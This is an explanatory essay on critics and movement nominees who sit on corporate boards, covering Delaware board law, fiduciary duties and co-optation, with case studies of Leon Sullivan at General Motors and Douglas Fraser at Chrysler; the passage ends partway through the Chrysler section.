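# Movement-affiliated directors on the boards of companies they want to restrain

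## What a board seat gives a critic, and what it demands

A movement-affiliated director is a voting member of a company's board who belongs to, or was nominated by, a movement that wants the company to limit or change what it does. Such directors have sat on the boards of large companies for more than fifty years. General Motors added a minister active in civil rights to its board in 1971, and Chrysler added the president of its workers' union in 1980. The aluminium producer Alcoa later appointed the head of a conservation group, and ExxonMobil shareholders elected three candidates nominated by a climate campaign. At the AI developer OpenAI, several directors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways of doing the most good. Supporters of the practice expect these directors to restrain the company from inside, but sceptics expect them to become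 less critical once they join the board. Much depends on the legal terms of the seat, which limit what one vote can do and determine whom the director must serve.

### What a board decides, and how it votes

In most companies the shareholders elect the board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it decides matters too large to leave to the executives, such as a merger, a dividend or a new issue of shares. American law on boards is largely the law of Delaware. The consumer advocate Mark Green complained in *The Case for Corporate Democracy* (1980) that about half of the Fortune 500 already had their legal home there.

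The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's affairs under the board's direction. By default, each director has one vote, a majority of the seats makes a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting), and a majority of the directors present decides. Six directors can therefore hold a valid meeting of a ten-member board, and four of them can bind the company. If all ten attend, a lone critic can change the result only when the other nine split five to four in favor of a motion. The critic's vote against it then makes a tie, and the motion fails.

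A director normally cannot act for the company alone. The last remaining director of a three-seat board granted himself twenty-five million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that he had no power to do so, because one director out of three is not a quorum.

The lone director can still attend meetings, ask for papers, question the executives directly and put a dissent in the minutes. Under the Delaware Code, a board may act in writing without meeting only if every director consents, so a single refusal forces the others to meet and talk. They can then outvote the critic, and they can also hand a subject to a committee that excludes the critic.

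Directors need good information to ask good questions, and most of it comes from the people the board supervises. The legal scholar Kelli Alces points out that directors work part time and, before a vote, hear from officers or from experts the officers chose. Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, call the ordinary director "thinly informed" and short of resources. A critic who joins without a staff has the same problem as other directors, and has fewer allies to ask for information.

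### How critics get in

The simplest way for a critic to get a board seat is to be invited by management and the sitting directors, who put the critic on the company's own list of candidates. They choose which critic to invite, and they can leave the name off the next list. American critics in the 1970s had hardly any other way onto a board. Green cites a finding that incumbent managements had won 99.9 per cent of board elections since 1967.

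A critic who gets a seat through a bargain has a stronger position. A union, for example, may accept lower wages in return for a seat. In a proxy contest, a dissident investor runs its own candidates against management's and has to win over other shareholders, many of whom don't sympathize with the movement and want to hear about returns. Some countries give employees a legal right to elect directors. In Germany, these directors fill up to half of the supervisory board, the upper board that appoints and monitors the executives. A donor can make a seat a condition of a grant, as happened at OpenAI in 2017. A company's leaders can also write the right to elect directors into its charter, as the leaders of the AI company Anthropic did in 2023, two years after its founding, for a trust that now elects most of the board.

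How a critic joined the board matters most when someone wants to remove them. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without cause. But if the charter lets one class of shares elect a director, only that class can remove its director without cause. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others. A critic with charter rights like these can outlast an angry management, which an invited critic can seldom do.

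### Whom the director must serve

Every director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty, to the organisation they serve and not to whoever nominated them. The Delaware Court of Chancery restated this in April 2026, in a dispute about a maker of biodegradable food packaging.

About eighty friends-and-family investors had put some $90 million into Footprint. Their agreement let them designate a director and barred the company from altering their rights without that director's vote. On paper, this gave the director a veto, which a lone director normally lacks. The investors alleged that their designee then voted with the rest of the board for a series of amendments that reduced and finally abolished their rights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) classifies this as "a rogue designee". The ninth version of the agreement also abolished the designated seat. The investors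 sued, arguing that the agreement implied a promise to protect them.

The court rejected that argument in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc* (2026). The judge, J. Travis Laster, wrote that Delaware "does not generally recognize constituency directors" (quoted in Jenkins, *Fiduciary Duties*, 2026). Directors serve the stockholders as one body, and a director who favours the appointing group over the company breaches the duty of loyalty. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Duties of Blockholder Directors* (2026), the court reasoned that any other rule would leave the director serving two masters. In a second opinion in May, Laster let some of the investors' other claims go forward. He also criticised the board for writing that it had duties to its "stakeholders", which suggested to him that it did not fully understand whom directors serve.

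Even investors with a contract cannot instruct their director, so a movement without a contract cannot either. Its nominee has to argue from the company's own interest, for example that discrimination invites lawsuits or that an oil company is misjudging future demand. Harm to the rest of the world is not enough by itself. The Court of Chancery held in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case about Meta, that directors owe "firm-specific" duties. A critic still has plenty of room, since boards make most of their choices within the law and can defend many of them as good for the company in the long run.

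Directors might not act as legal doctrine requires. Gelter and Helleringer (2015), in *Lift Not the Painted Veil*, see something close to hypocrisy in laws that put employee representatives on boards but seem to forbid them to press employees' interests. They cite behavioural research suggesting that directors tend to favour whoever appointed them, to keep their seats. If so, a critic invited by management is likely to drift towards its views, and one who depends on the votes of a union or campaign is likely to drift much less.

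Confidentiality is usually part of the same duty of loyalty, according to JD Supra's *Practical Tips on Board Confidentiality*. After the investor Carl Icahn's funds won a board seat at Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, their nominee gave them board documents, which they used in a lawsuit against the other directors. The court ordered the passages that used those documents struck out. Duane Morris' *Circle of Trust* gives two exceptions under which a director may share confidential information with a stockholder. The stockholder must either have put the director on the board by contract or by its own voting power, or be one that the director also serves in a controlling or fiduciary role. Nominating a candidate for others to elect is not enough. The Icahn nominee had also accepted a code of conduct that forbade sharing, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance noted in *The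 Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (2024).

When a movement puts one of its own on a board, its members may not hear what happens in the meetings, so they can't easily tell a director who is fighting hard and losing from one who has stopped fighting.

Recusal, or staying out of a decision in which one has a conflicting interest, can exclude the critic from the subject that justified the seat. A union president has an obvious conflict when the board discusses its offer to the union, as does the head of a charity when the company considers donating to it. The Delaware Code does not ban such dealings. One way to shield them from challenge is for the directors to know the material facts and a majority of those without an interest to approve, so the safe course for a conflicted director is to let the others decide.

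At a nonprofit, by contrast, a director may have a legal duty to restrain the organisation. *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* (Aprill and Horwitz, 2025) explains that a charity's directors must serve the charity "in light of its purposes", no matter who chose them. At a nonprofit such as OpenAI's, whose stated purpose concerns the public, this may mean holding the organisation back even at great cost to its income. The director still owes that duty to the mission in the charter, not to a movement with its own interpretation of the mission. The paper gives the example of student trustees, who must legally act for the university even though their classmates expect them to speak for students. Some colleges avoid this conflict by giving student representatives no vote. At Cooper Union in New York, the student representative attends, leaves for certain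 sessions, and has any objection noted in the minutes.

Public benefit corporations fall in between. They have shareholders, but their charters also name a public benefit. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that their directors need not get stockholders the highest price when control of the company changes hands (*Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and the benefit named in its charter. A critic on such a board can therefore argue for restraint without having to justify it in terms of profit.

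### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley

Companies have their own reasons for wanting a critic on the board. The classic account is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate power and improve farming in a poor region. Selznick used "co-optation" to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to its stability or existence.

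He separated two forms. In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs to look legitimate gives outsiders a visible place and a share of the responsibility but keeps the power. The Authority's local farmers' associations were largely of this kind. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real influence, often without a title, to people who could do it serious damage. The Authority left much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, the lobby of the better-off farmers, and they defended the Authority politically. In return, its agricultural staff adopted their outlook, opposed other New Deal agencies that helped poorer farmers, and gave up plans to keep broad strips of reservoir shore publicly owned.

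Co-optation therefore changed the Authority as well as its critics, which people who use the word as an insult tend to forget. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015) reports that Selznick was still warning fifty years later that co-optation can compromise too many of an organisation's own goals. The distinction suggests that a critic's influence on a company board depends less on the title than on what the critic can threaten. If a director has a strike or a large shareholding in reserve, the company may have to change its policies to avoid a conflict. A director who brings only a good reputation is more likely to lend it to the company than to get anything in return.

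### Directors for the public

In the 1970s, American reformers tried to design a board seat that management could not hand out as a favour. The railway company Penn Central had collapsed in 1970, and a wave of scandals over questionable corporate payments followed. The SEC Historical Society recounts in *The Center for Audit Quality Gallery on Corporate Governance* that these events brought boards scrutiny they had not faced since the New Deal. Green quotes one Penn Central director, who recalled that its board members "took their fees and ... just sat there".

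Christopher Stone, a law professor, proposed public directors for the largest companies in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). A federal body would help choose them, and they would have staff and spend at least half their time on the job. A court could also appoint a specialised director to a company that kept breaking the law. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, wanted the federal government rather than the states to charter big companies. In *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976), he, Green and Joel Seligman proposed that each director watch over a field, such as employee welfare, consumer protection or the environment, but that shareholders elect the directors. In 1977, Conard wrote in *Reflections on Public Interest Directors* that lawyers could "no longer" ignore the idea of public-interest directors, even if its time had not yet come.

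Opponents doubted that a director representing the public could do the job. Colleagues who see an outsider as the agent of the government or a movement can settle things beforehand and bring only finished decisions to the meeting. A director who wins their trust in order to learn more may come to share their view. Loyalty is also difficult because the public has no single interest. A plant closure that cleans a river also costs jobs, and nobody has told the director which to prefer. The staff and working hours Stone proposed would help a director become better informed, but they would do much less about loyalty. *The Promise of Diversity, Inclusion, and Punishment in Corporate Governance* offers a partial answer, which is that directors show some promise when they are accountable to a group with a large stake of its own. That favours worker directors over directors who represent the public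 as a whole.

The evidence of the time was discouraging. Solomon (1978), in *Restructuring the Corporate Board of Directors*, studied Mattel, Northrop and Lockheed, which had added outside directors and board committees under court order, and concluded that board reform was too simple a remedy. The study did not test the proposals directly, because those outside directors were not critics with a cause. Green had the modest hope that even a few independent directors, with "adequate authority" and the right questions, could make another Penn Central less likely.

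Green was defending the Corporate Democracy Act, a 1980 bill that would have required a majority of independent directors and shareholder nomination of directors at some 800 large companies. The US Chamber of Commerce called it the "Corporate Destruction Act", and Congress never passed it. The SEC Historical Society notes that opposition to major reform had grown by 1982. American critics continued to get board seats one company at a time.

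### Telling whether a seat worked

Four things are worth asking about each of those seats, and they call for different evidence.

Capture happens when a director drifts towards management's view, or is bought, and no longer restrains the company. The signs are in the director's votes and statements before and after joining, and in the money they receive. A board normally sets its own members' pay, so a critic's income comes to depend partly on fellow directors. A softer tone proves little, since the director may have learned something the movement did not know. Open dissent or a resignation on principle is better evidence against capture, because the director gives something up by it.

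Backlash means action by management, employees, investors or politicians against the director, the movement or the arrangement that created the seat. It is the easiest of the four to observe, since it takes forms such as a dismissal, a lawsuit or a change in the charter. It is harder to show that the seat provoked it, because the company may have been fighting the movement for years.

A movement loses credibility when its members or outsiders trust it less because one of its people holds a board seat. Resignations, lost donations and hostile votes at a union's convention would be evidence of this if they came from people who had trusted the movement before. Complaints from its old enemies would be weak evidence.

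A board seat is effective if it leads the company to change its conduct when it otherwise would not have, but nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. Companies often concede during a campaign in the hope of avoiding the director, and the credit then belongs to the campaign. The strike threat, boycott or new law that won the seat continues to put pressure on the company, so a later reform may owe nothing to the director. A company that invites a critic onto its board may also have already decided to change. Confidentiality leads to the opposite error, underestimating a director's influence, because a bad plan that the director talks the board out of may leave no public trace.

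The best evidence of a director's influence at a single company is a dated record showing that executives proposed something, the director objected, and the board backed down while outside pressure stayed the same. Across many companies, researchers can get stronger evidence where a law gives workers board seats only in firms above a certain size or founded before a certain date, because they can compare firms on either side of the cutoff.

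## General Motors: Leon Sullivan and South Africa, 1971 to 1987

In early 1970, four Washington lawyers founded the Project for Corporate Responsibility and bought shares in General Motors, then the largest corporation in the world, which let them propose resolutions for its annual meeting. GM's management tried to keep their resolutions off the agenda, arguing that they raised social issues, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, overruled the company (Levy 2018, *Black Power, Inc*). The lawyers called their effort Campaign GM.

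One of their two resolutions would have set up a shareholders' committee to study GM's record on safety, pollution, mass transit and minority hiring. The other would have added three representatives of the public to the board. Jacobs reports in *Corporation Votes Proxy Favoring GM Management* that Harvard University decided to vote its 287,000 shares against both. Harvard's governing body objected that directors should not represent "special interests or groups", which is much the same objection Delaware judges make today.

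### The invitation

Both resolutions failed, but the campaign had also called for a Black director and won the support of two Black members of Congress, Shirley Chisholm and Louis Stokes. In January 1971 GM announced that Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, would join its board. The Project for Corporate Responsibility welcomed the appointment but deplored the fact that GM had let no one outside the board help choose him. Ralph Nader called GM's changes "purely cosmetic".

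In Levy's account, the other directors expected Sullivan to improve the company's public image after a series of labour disputes and discrimination suits. This is close to what Selznick meant by formal co-optation. But Sullivan had more than a good reputation. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles* describes how, from 1958, he helped organise some 400 Black ministers in Philadelphia, who urged their congregations to boycott companies that refused to hire Black people into professional and managerial jobs. He also ran Opportunities Industrialization Centers (OIC), a job-training organisation with branches in more than seventy American cities.

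Sullivan told a Black newspaper that he knew GM would use him as a symbol, "but I am going to use them". He would be one of 23 directors. When he accepted the post, he warned that he would soon resign if Black people did not make large and measurable gains at the company, according to Time's *The Black on GM's Board*. He could resign without any other director's vote, and a public resignation would have turned the good publicity from his appointment into bad publicity.

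### Speaking against the board

GM had made cars in Port Elizabeth, South Africa, since the 1920s. Since 1948 the country's government had enforced apartheid, a legal system of racial segregation and white rule. In February 1971 the Episcopal Church, which owned 12,574 GM shares, asked the company to end its manufacturing there, and Sullivan soon publicly supported the request.

Sullivan's remarks in the press worried John Mayer, a banker on the GM board. Mayer wrote to him on 22 February, a week before Sullivan's first board meeting. Mayer did not object to Sullivan's opinion of apartheid, but he thought a director should keep such comments for the boardroom, and he warned that public ones would damage Sullivan's influence. "If you make a success, your people will surely benefit," he added.

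Sullivan did not take the advice. At the annual meeting in May, he gave a long and emotional speech for the church's resolution, which every other director opposed. He said American companies were helping to sustain apartheid "by their very presence" (quoted in Berstein and Miller 1971). The chairman, James Roche, replied for the board that GM had to obey the law of each country and that leaving might make matters worse. A reporter at the meeting could recall no earlier public disagreement among GM's directors.

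The resolution got 1.3 per cent of the vote. Three new Campaign GM proposals got between 1.1 and 2.4 per cent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Shareholders Reject Campaign GM, Also Defeat South Africa Proposal*. One of them would have let consumers, dealers and employees nominate directors. Most shareholders vote by proxy before a meeting, so a speech at the meeting could hardly have changed the count. Still, Sullivan now knew that neither the board nor the shareholders supported him.

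When the church tried again in 1972, Sullivan told his colleagues that he would stay silent. He changed his mind after a South African exile who had grown up a mile from the Port Elizabeth plant described abuses there. He condemned apartheid, but this time he said that companies should leave or stay depending on which would change the system. He told reporters that GM was trying to cooperate with him and that he was doing his best "from the inside". The Harvard Crimson later noted that by 1975 he had not persuaded a single company to withdraw.

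Levy takes the 1972 speech as a sign that the board seat had changed Sullivan. The order of events fits that reading, since Sullivan became more discreet within fifteen months of a colleague's warning to be so. Money was also involved, though it did not go to him personally. Soon after his appointment, GM started a programme with OIC that had trained 100 Black dealers and mechanics by May 1972. OIC depended on corporate donations and government grants, so a break with GM could have hurt the organisation he had spent years building.

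But a director who keeps being outvoted will get nothing unless he asks for something his colleagues might grant, which would also explain the change. Sullivan still voted against management on some issues. Webb (2019), in *The Sullivan Principles at Work*, found from Sullivan's papers that he consistently voted for GM to stop selling vehicles to the South African police and military, and that no other director did.

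### Dealers, suppliers and jobs at home

Sullivan had more success in the United States, at least with GM's purchasing. By his own tally, which Time published after he had spent five years on the board, GM had raised its advertising in Black publications from 66,000 lines a year to 1.3 million, opened an account at each of the country's 84 Black-owned banks, and placed $2.5 billion of insurance on its buildings with Black underwriters. When he joined, GM bought at most $2 million of parts and supplies a year from Black manufacturers, and he expected it to buy as much as $50 million in 1976.

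Sullivan counted more than 5,000 Black people placed in white-collar jobs since he joined GM's board, along with another 2,500 skilled workers and apprentices. Yet Black employees held 16.8 per cent of blue-collar jobs in 1975, no more than in 1972, and 7 per cent of white-collar jobs, the same as in 1973. He had called for hundreds of Black dealerships. GM had 33 out of 12,000, up from 12, which he admitted was "a pittance."

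Sullivan set numerical targets, such as 100 Black dealerships and $100 million of purchases from Black-owned companies by 1978, and met about a dozen senior staff at least twice a year to review progress. Time reported that he conceded the board had begun to take a more "humanist" attitude before he joined, and said he was trying to speed up the change.

The results suggest that a director who keeps asking can get a company to move its advertising, bank deposits and insurance, because a few managers can make those decisions. This pressure seems to help less with dealerships, which need buyers with capital, and with jobs, which depend on the company hiring. GM was not hiring during the slump in car sales of 1974 and 1975. Sullivan blamed the slump for the slow progress, and Time largely agreed.

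Sullivan probably deserves some credit for the purchasing, but nobody can say how much. The figures come from him, and Time did not compare them with Ford's or Chrysler's. Some of GM's new spending would surely have come without him, because large American companies were moving the same way. By Levy's count, the number of Black directors in the Fortune 500 rose from one in 1969 to fifty-four by the end of 1972.

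### A code of conduct for South Africa

In 1975 Sullivan visited South Africa on a trip sponsored by GM and the US State Department. A representative of the garment workers' union advised him to demand that American companies offer the same working conditions as at home, rather than press for withdrawal. The head of the Black chamber of commerce also opposed sanctions. These were real opinions, but they were a poor sample because Black South Africans who openly backed sanctions were taking a serious risk and may have been breaking the law.

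Sullivan came home and drafted a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, later known as the Sullivan Principles. GM's directors at first refused to adopt it, saying it would interfere in another country's affairs. According to Sullivan's memoir, which Levy follows, he then threatened to leave the board. GM agreed to adopt the code if he could recruit enough other companies.

This is the best evidence that Sullivan's board seat changed a decision on South Africa. He objected, he had a credible threat, and the board changed its decision. But the evidence comes from Sullivan himself, and outside pressure was rising at the same time. Frank Cary, the chairman of IBM and Sullivan's main ally in recruiting companies, was warning other executives about a boycott by the city of Gary, Indiana, and a sanctions bill in Congress. Cary thought companies might have to leave South Africa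 altogether if they did nothing.

Cary arranged for Sullivan to meet executives from fifteen companies at an IBM training centre on Long Island, away from the press. During the negotiations that followed, the companies removed a clause that would have made compliance a condition of any new investment. They also insisted on a private code with no government oversight. In June 1976, South African police fired on school students protesting in Soweto, a Black township outside Johannesburg. More executives came to support the code during the months of international outrage that followed.

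Twelve companies, including GM, Ford and IBM, signed in March 1977. The code had six points:

1. No racial segregation in eating, comfort and work facilities.
2. Fair employment practices for all employees.
3. Equal pay for equal or comparable work.
4. Training to prepare substantial numbers of Black and other nonwhite employees for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs.
5. More of them in management and supervision.
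6. Better housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health facilities outside work.

Sullivan's original code of conduct did not require companies to recognise Black trade unions or oppose the apartheid laws. He added union rights in 1979, and in 1984 he asked companies to work to end discriminatory laws.

The number of signatories rose to 135 within two years and to about 150 in the early 1980s. Universities contributed a lot to this increase. Students wanted them to sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa, and in October 1977 more than fifty university presidents urged the companies to sign. Sullivan said the response had been disappointing until then.

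### Grading the companies

Critics on campus soon asked how anyone could know whether the signatories were keeping their promises. The companies responded by hiring Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Boston, to collect questionnaires and publish ratings. The North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *State Investments with South African Investors* (1986) lists three ratings, with category I for "making good progress", category II for "making progress", and category III for a fail. Most signatories passed each year. The ratings relied on the companies' own reports, and some companies never returned the questionnaires. A group of ministers close to Sullivan toured twenty-four signatories' operations in South Africa and harshly criticized self-monitoring in their report.

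In Little's first report, three quarters of the reporting companies had integrated their facilities, and 55 of 78 had common benefit plans for all races. In 1978, a visitor from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a group of religious and other investors that had doubted the code, confirmed some of this. He found companies spending heavily to desegregate canteens, toilets and locker rooms that local managers had earlier told him they could not afford to rebuild.

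Promotion was harder, and overall figures could be misleading. Ford announced that it had increased its nonwhite salaried staff by 187 per cent in three years, but the South African Institute of Race Relations found that 108 of 165 new employees were "Coloured", the apartheid government's category for people of mixed ancestry, and only 57 were Black.

At GM's own plant, white workers still held most supervisory posts. When the company promoted Black hourly workers, it also upgraded white ones, so the gap stayed much the same. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history based partly on interviews with former workers, quotes a Coloured GM employee who remembered whites holding all the senior positions. Mlungwana Mini, a Black GM worker, recalled that when he interviewed for a better-paid skilled trade, the panel told him it was not for Black people. He finally got the promotion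 in 1985.

GM was therefore not a model for the other signatories, as a *Fortune* journalist remarked in 1978, and Sullivan did little to expose this. Webb found that Sullivan objected when the institute that audited Ford pressed for an outside audit of GM. That looks more like capture than anything he said in 1972, because he was protecting his own company from a check that the code badly needed. One archived letter isn't enough to establish his motives, but it is hard to reconcile with his complaints about companies that evaded scrutiny.

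### A reason to stay

Many anti-apartheid activists thought the code did harm, because it gave companies a respectable reason to stay in South Africa. Companies there paid taxes to the government and supplied it with goods, even if they integrated their canteens. Emma Mashinini, who led a South African shop workers' union, called the Principles "just good cosmetics for the outside world". Nelson Mthombeni of the textile workers' union said that some American companies cited the code to keep unions out of their factories. In a 1980 study for the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group in Washington, Elizabeth Schmidt found that only Ford and Kellogg had recognised Black unions, and only Kellogg had signed a contract with one.

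Signing the Principles could protect a company from American divestment laws. By late 1986 about twenty states had a law or policy on selling shares in companies tied to South Africa. Many required public funds to sell only if a company had not signed the Principles, or had signed but failed to get a passing grade. In 1985 the treasurer's office in North Carolina counted 61 companies tied to South Africa among the state's investments, of which 51 were signatories. A law aimed only at companies that refused to sign would have let the state keep its shares in those 51.

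Defenders of the code replied that it brought Black workers practical gains. Pat Horn, a white union activist who taught literacy to factory workers, recalled that people at American companies and Sullivan signatories generally fared better than those at South African ones. Unions singled out foreign-owned plants because allies abroad could put pressure on the parent company, and they could cite the Principles as a published promise. South Africa legalised Black membership of registered unions in 1979. The signatories' own committee said the code had contributed to this change, but the signatories had an interest in saying so. South African employers also needed skilled Black labour and feared more unrest.

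Congress wrote a code nearly identical to Sullivan's into the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 for American companies with more than 25 employees in South Africa. Sullivan had been campaigning for a compulsory code since 1983, over the objections of many signatories. But the Act contained no penalty for breaking the code.

The gains for workers were probably smaller than the companies advertised, but less trivial than Mashinini suggested. Horn and Mthombeni may both have been right, since a company could pay better than its neighbours and still fight a union. On the larger question, the critics have the stronger case for the years before 1984. Doerner observed in *South Africa Pullout Parade* that, until then, even most American critics of apartheid accepted that companies following the code were good corporate citizens.

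Sullivan lost some of his standing over this. A reader of the *Afro-American*, a Black newspaper in Baltimore, asked in 1977 whether Black people in positions of influence had learned nothing from their own civil rights struggle. Other activists called him a sellout. But he also had prominent defenders, including the civil rights leader Roy Wilkins.

Sullivan himself had doubts about the programme. In 1978 he told a journalist that some companies were using it as a "copout". Harold Sims, a former civil rights leader who had become a vice president at Johnson & Johnson, warned him that he could lose the company's help over such remarks. Sullivan wrote to a bishop in Cape Town to ask whether the code was having any effect, because he wanted to know if he was wasting his time. In 1985 police arrested him at a protest at the South African embassy in Washington.

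### GM leaves

In May 1986 GM stopped selling vehicles to the South African police and military, as Sullivan had long urged. The chairman, Roger Smith, said the company was complying with American sanctions. At the annual meeting that day, management had opposed a shareholder motion asking GM to end these sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Halts Sales to South Africa Police, Military* (1986). GM gave up few sales, since it had expected to sell the security forces fewer than 100 vehicles that year.

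Smith still wanted to keep the plants. A 1986 White House digest held by the Reagan Library (2025) lists him as an advocate of "Staying and Building in South Africa". But in October he announced that GM would sell them to a group led by local management, citing years of losses and the government's slowness in ending apartheid. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Sell S. Africa Plants; Apartheid, Financial Woes Cited* (1986) thought that the company mainly wanted to avoid trouble with American consumers and investors, and that poor sales had made the decision easier.

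The pressure had grown a great deal since a new wave of unrest began in South Africa in 1984. Doerner counted at least 15 states and 116 colleges and universities that had sold, or planned to sell, their shares in companies with South African holdings. GM had lost money in the country since 1982. Congress had also just passed the Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The timing was urgent because GM planned to finance the buyers and lend the new company $44 million to clear its debts, and the act's ban on new investment might make such loans illegal on 16 November. Daily Investor's *The strange deal where General Motors paid four South Africans to take* reports that Mark Barnes, then at a South African merchant bank, later said on a podcast that sanctions had made GM a forced seller.

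Sullivan had asked the board to leave South Africa fifteen years earlier, and nothing suggests that his arguments there eventually persuaded it. Losses, divestment and the new law explain the timing much better. He contributed indirectly by keeping the issue in front of the public, but his code also helped companies resist the campaigners who eventually drove many of them out. All four companies that announced or privately confirmed their departure that week, including GM and IBM, had signed the code.

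The plant's 3,000 workers, about 60 per cent of them Black, kept their jobs under the new owners, but they had no say in the sale, and some went on strike. The Press (1986) reported that three unions complained that GM was leaving "at no cost to itself" after sixty years of profits and had provided for its managers but not its workers. Gomomo (1987), of the metalworkers' union, pointed out that GM kept licensing links with its successor, Delta.

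Sullivan called the departures a "big first step". He had given the South African government until 31 May 1987 to end apartheid, and three days after the deadline he called on the remaining American companies to leave within nine months. He also wanted a trade embargo and a break in diplomatic relations. He said that the code had been a catalyst for change but that Black South Africans still could not vote.

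The Reagan administration opposed Sullivan's call for U.S. companies to leave South Africa, and so did a council of 104 chief executives whose companies had signed the Principles. Asked whether the code could survive without him, Sullivan replied that people had kept the Ten Commandments without Moses. The Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* quotes the council's co-chairman, Allan Murray of Mobil, as saying, "We will now have to carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan."

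## Chrysler: the president of the car workers' union as a director

General Motors invited Leon Sullivan to join its board, but Douglas Fraser got his seat at Chrysler, the third-largest American carmaker, through a bargain. Fraser was president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), which represented workers at GM, Ford and Chrysler and could stop production at any of them with a strike. Chrysler was close to bankruptcy and needed the union to accept lower pay. Few critics of an American company have had so much power over it when they joined its board.

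### The price of lower wages

Lee Iacocca took over Chrysler in September 1978, soon after Henry Ford II had fired him from the Ford Motor Company. By 1979 Chrysler needed a government rescue. Iacocca and Fraser, the union's president, lobbied for one, and Congress and President Carter agreed to guarantee $1.5 billion of loans, which the government would repay if Chrysler could not. Joseph Califano, Carter's former health secretary, recalls in *A ringside seat* that Iacocca agreed to put Fraser on the board as part of the deal. Iacocca later recruited Califano to the board as well.

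Congress would help Chrysler only if its workers made concessions. Labor Notes' *Labor History* (1979) itemised the first round, which saved Chrysler $203 million compared with the contracts at GM and Ford. Annual raises came up to six months late, sick pay was almost frozen, pensioners waited for their increases, and Chrysler workers lost the personal days off that GM and Ford workers kept. The magazine, which was read by union activists and opposed the deal, estimated the cost at about $2,000 a worker.

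Members approved the contract by 25,221 votes to 11,258, though only a third of them voted. At Dodge Main, a plant that Chrysler was about to close, just 54 per cent were in favour. The contract did not oblige Chrysler to keep any plant open or maintain the number of jobs.

The union also won the right to name five companies a year that Chrysler's pension fund could not invest in because they did business in South Africa. About $7 million of the fund could go into projects such as nursing homes and home mortgages. Labor Notes considered these terms almost purely symbolic. It found most members cynical about the board seat, and a joke in one Detroit locker room was that Fraser had found himself a good job for when he retired.

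More concessions followed. The Walter P. Reuther Library, which holds the union's archives, counts three rounds in fourteen months. By the autumn of 1982 Chrysler workers earned about $2.07 an hour less than GM and Ford workers in comparable jobs.

Shareholders elected Fraser to one of 20 board seats on 13 May 1980. The Michigan Daily's *Fraser on board of directors* (1980) reported that, according to Chrysler executives, his vote total was less than half of one per cent below the average for the other 19 directors. Investors apparently had little objection to him. He skipped his first board meeting, held immediately after the vote, to attend a meeting of the union's executive board.

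### Why a union leader wanted a vote

Fraser argued for the seat on the grounds that bargaining comes too late, telling reporters it was not enough for a union to "argue about decisions that are already made". He had grounds for this complaint, because American law entitles unions to negotiate over the effects of a company's strategic decisions but not over the decisions themselves. At Dodge Main, the union had won workers only a claim, by seniority, on vacancies at other Chrysler plants. A director could object while the company was still deciding whether to close a plant. Fraser said the UAW would also demand seats at GM and Ford when their contracts came up in 1982, but it did not get them.

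Some people doubted that Fraser could represent all of Chrysler's shareholders. He answered that the workers "have more at stake than any officer of the company", or than any shareholder. That may well have been true of people whose jobs and pensions depended on Chrysler, but it did not answer the legal objection. *Union Directors and Fiduciary Duties under State Corporate Law* points out that even where employees own stock, the law judges a union director by the welfare of the shareholders as a whole.

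Iacocca said he saw no conflict of interest, and Fraser promised to leave the room when directors discussed contract talks with the UAW. This resolved only the most obvious conflict, because Fraser still meant to take part in board decisions on new models, factories and executive pay, all of which affect what a union can ask for in its next contract.

Many trade unionists disliked the arrangement for the opposite reason. Thomas Donahue, an official of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had warned in 1976 that a union sharing in management would probably be "the junior partner in success and the senior partner in failure". *Union Representatives as Corporate Directors* (McCormick, 1982) shows that American labour law rested on a similar view. Courts and the National Labor Relations Board had kept employer and employee apart because they assumed the two sides' interests were opposed.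 Fraser acknowledged that his election was controversial inside his own union.

The harshest version of the charge came from the far-left World Socialist Web Site (2008), whose obituary of Fraser accused him of collaborating with the government to impose concessions on his members and said Chrysler gave him the board seat in return. Serving on the board can't have been what first persuaded Fraser to support concessions, since he was already urging workers to accept sacrifices in 1979, before he had attended a board meeting. Chrysler could still have given him the seat in exchange for his support. But he had a good reason to support the concessions even without the seat, because members could have lost their jobs if Chrysler had gone bankrupt.

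### What Fraser did with the seat

Fraser gained detailed knowledge of the company. In a speech broadcast on Minnesota Public Radio's *Minnesota Meeting* (1984), he described a utility truck that Chrysler had designed and then dropped. GM and Ford sold such trucks, and he guessed that they made $2,000 on each. Fraser had seen the clay model and knew that Chrysler had lacked the billion dollars needed to start production. An outsider might have thought its managers stupid to stay out of the market.

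He also said that he had all of Chrysler's information and could pass it on, which he thought made bargaining more rational. Other union nominees had less freedom. Appelbaum and Hunter (2004), in *Union Participation in Strategic Decisions of Corporations*, note that the law gave such directors little guidance on what they could tell the unions that nominated them, and that management's lawyers tended to advise them to share nothing.

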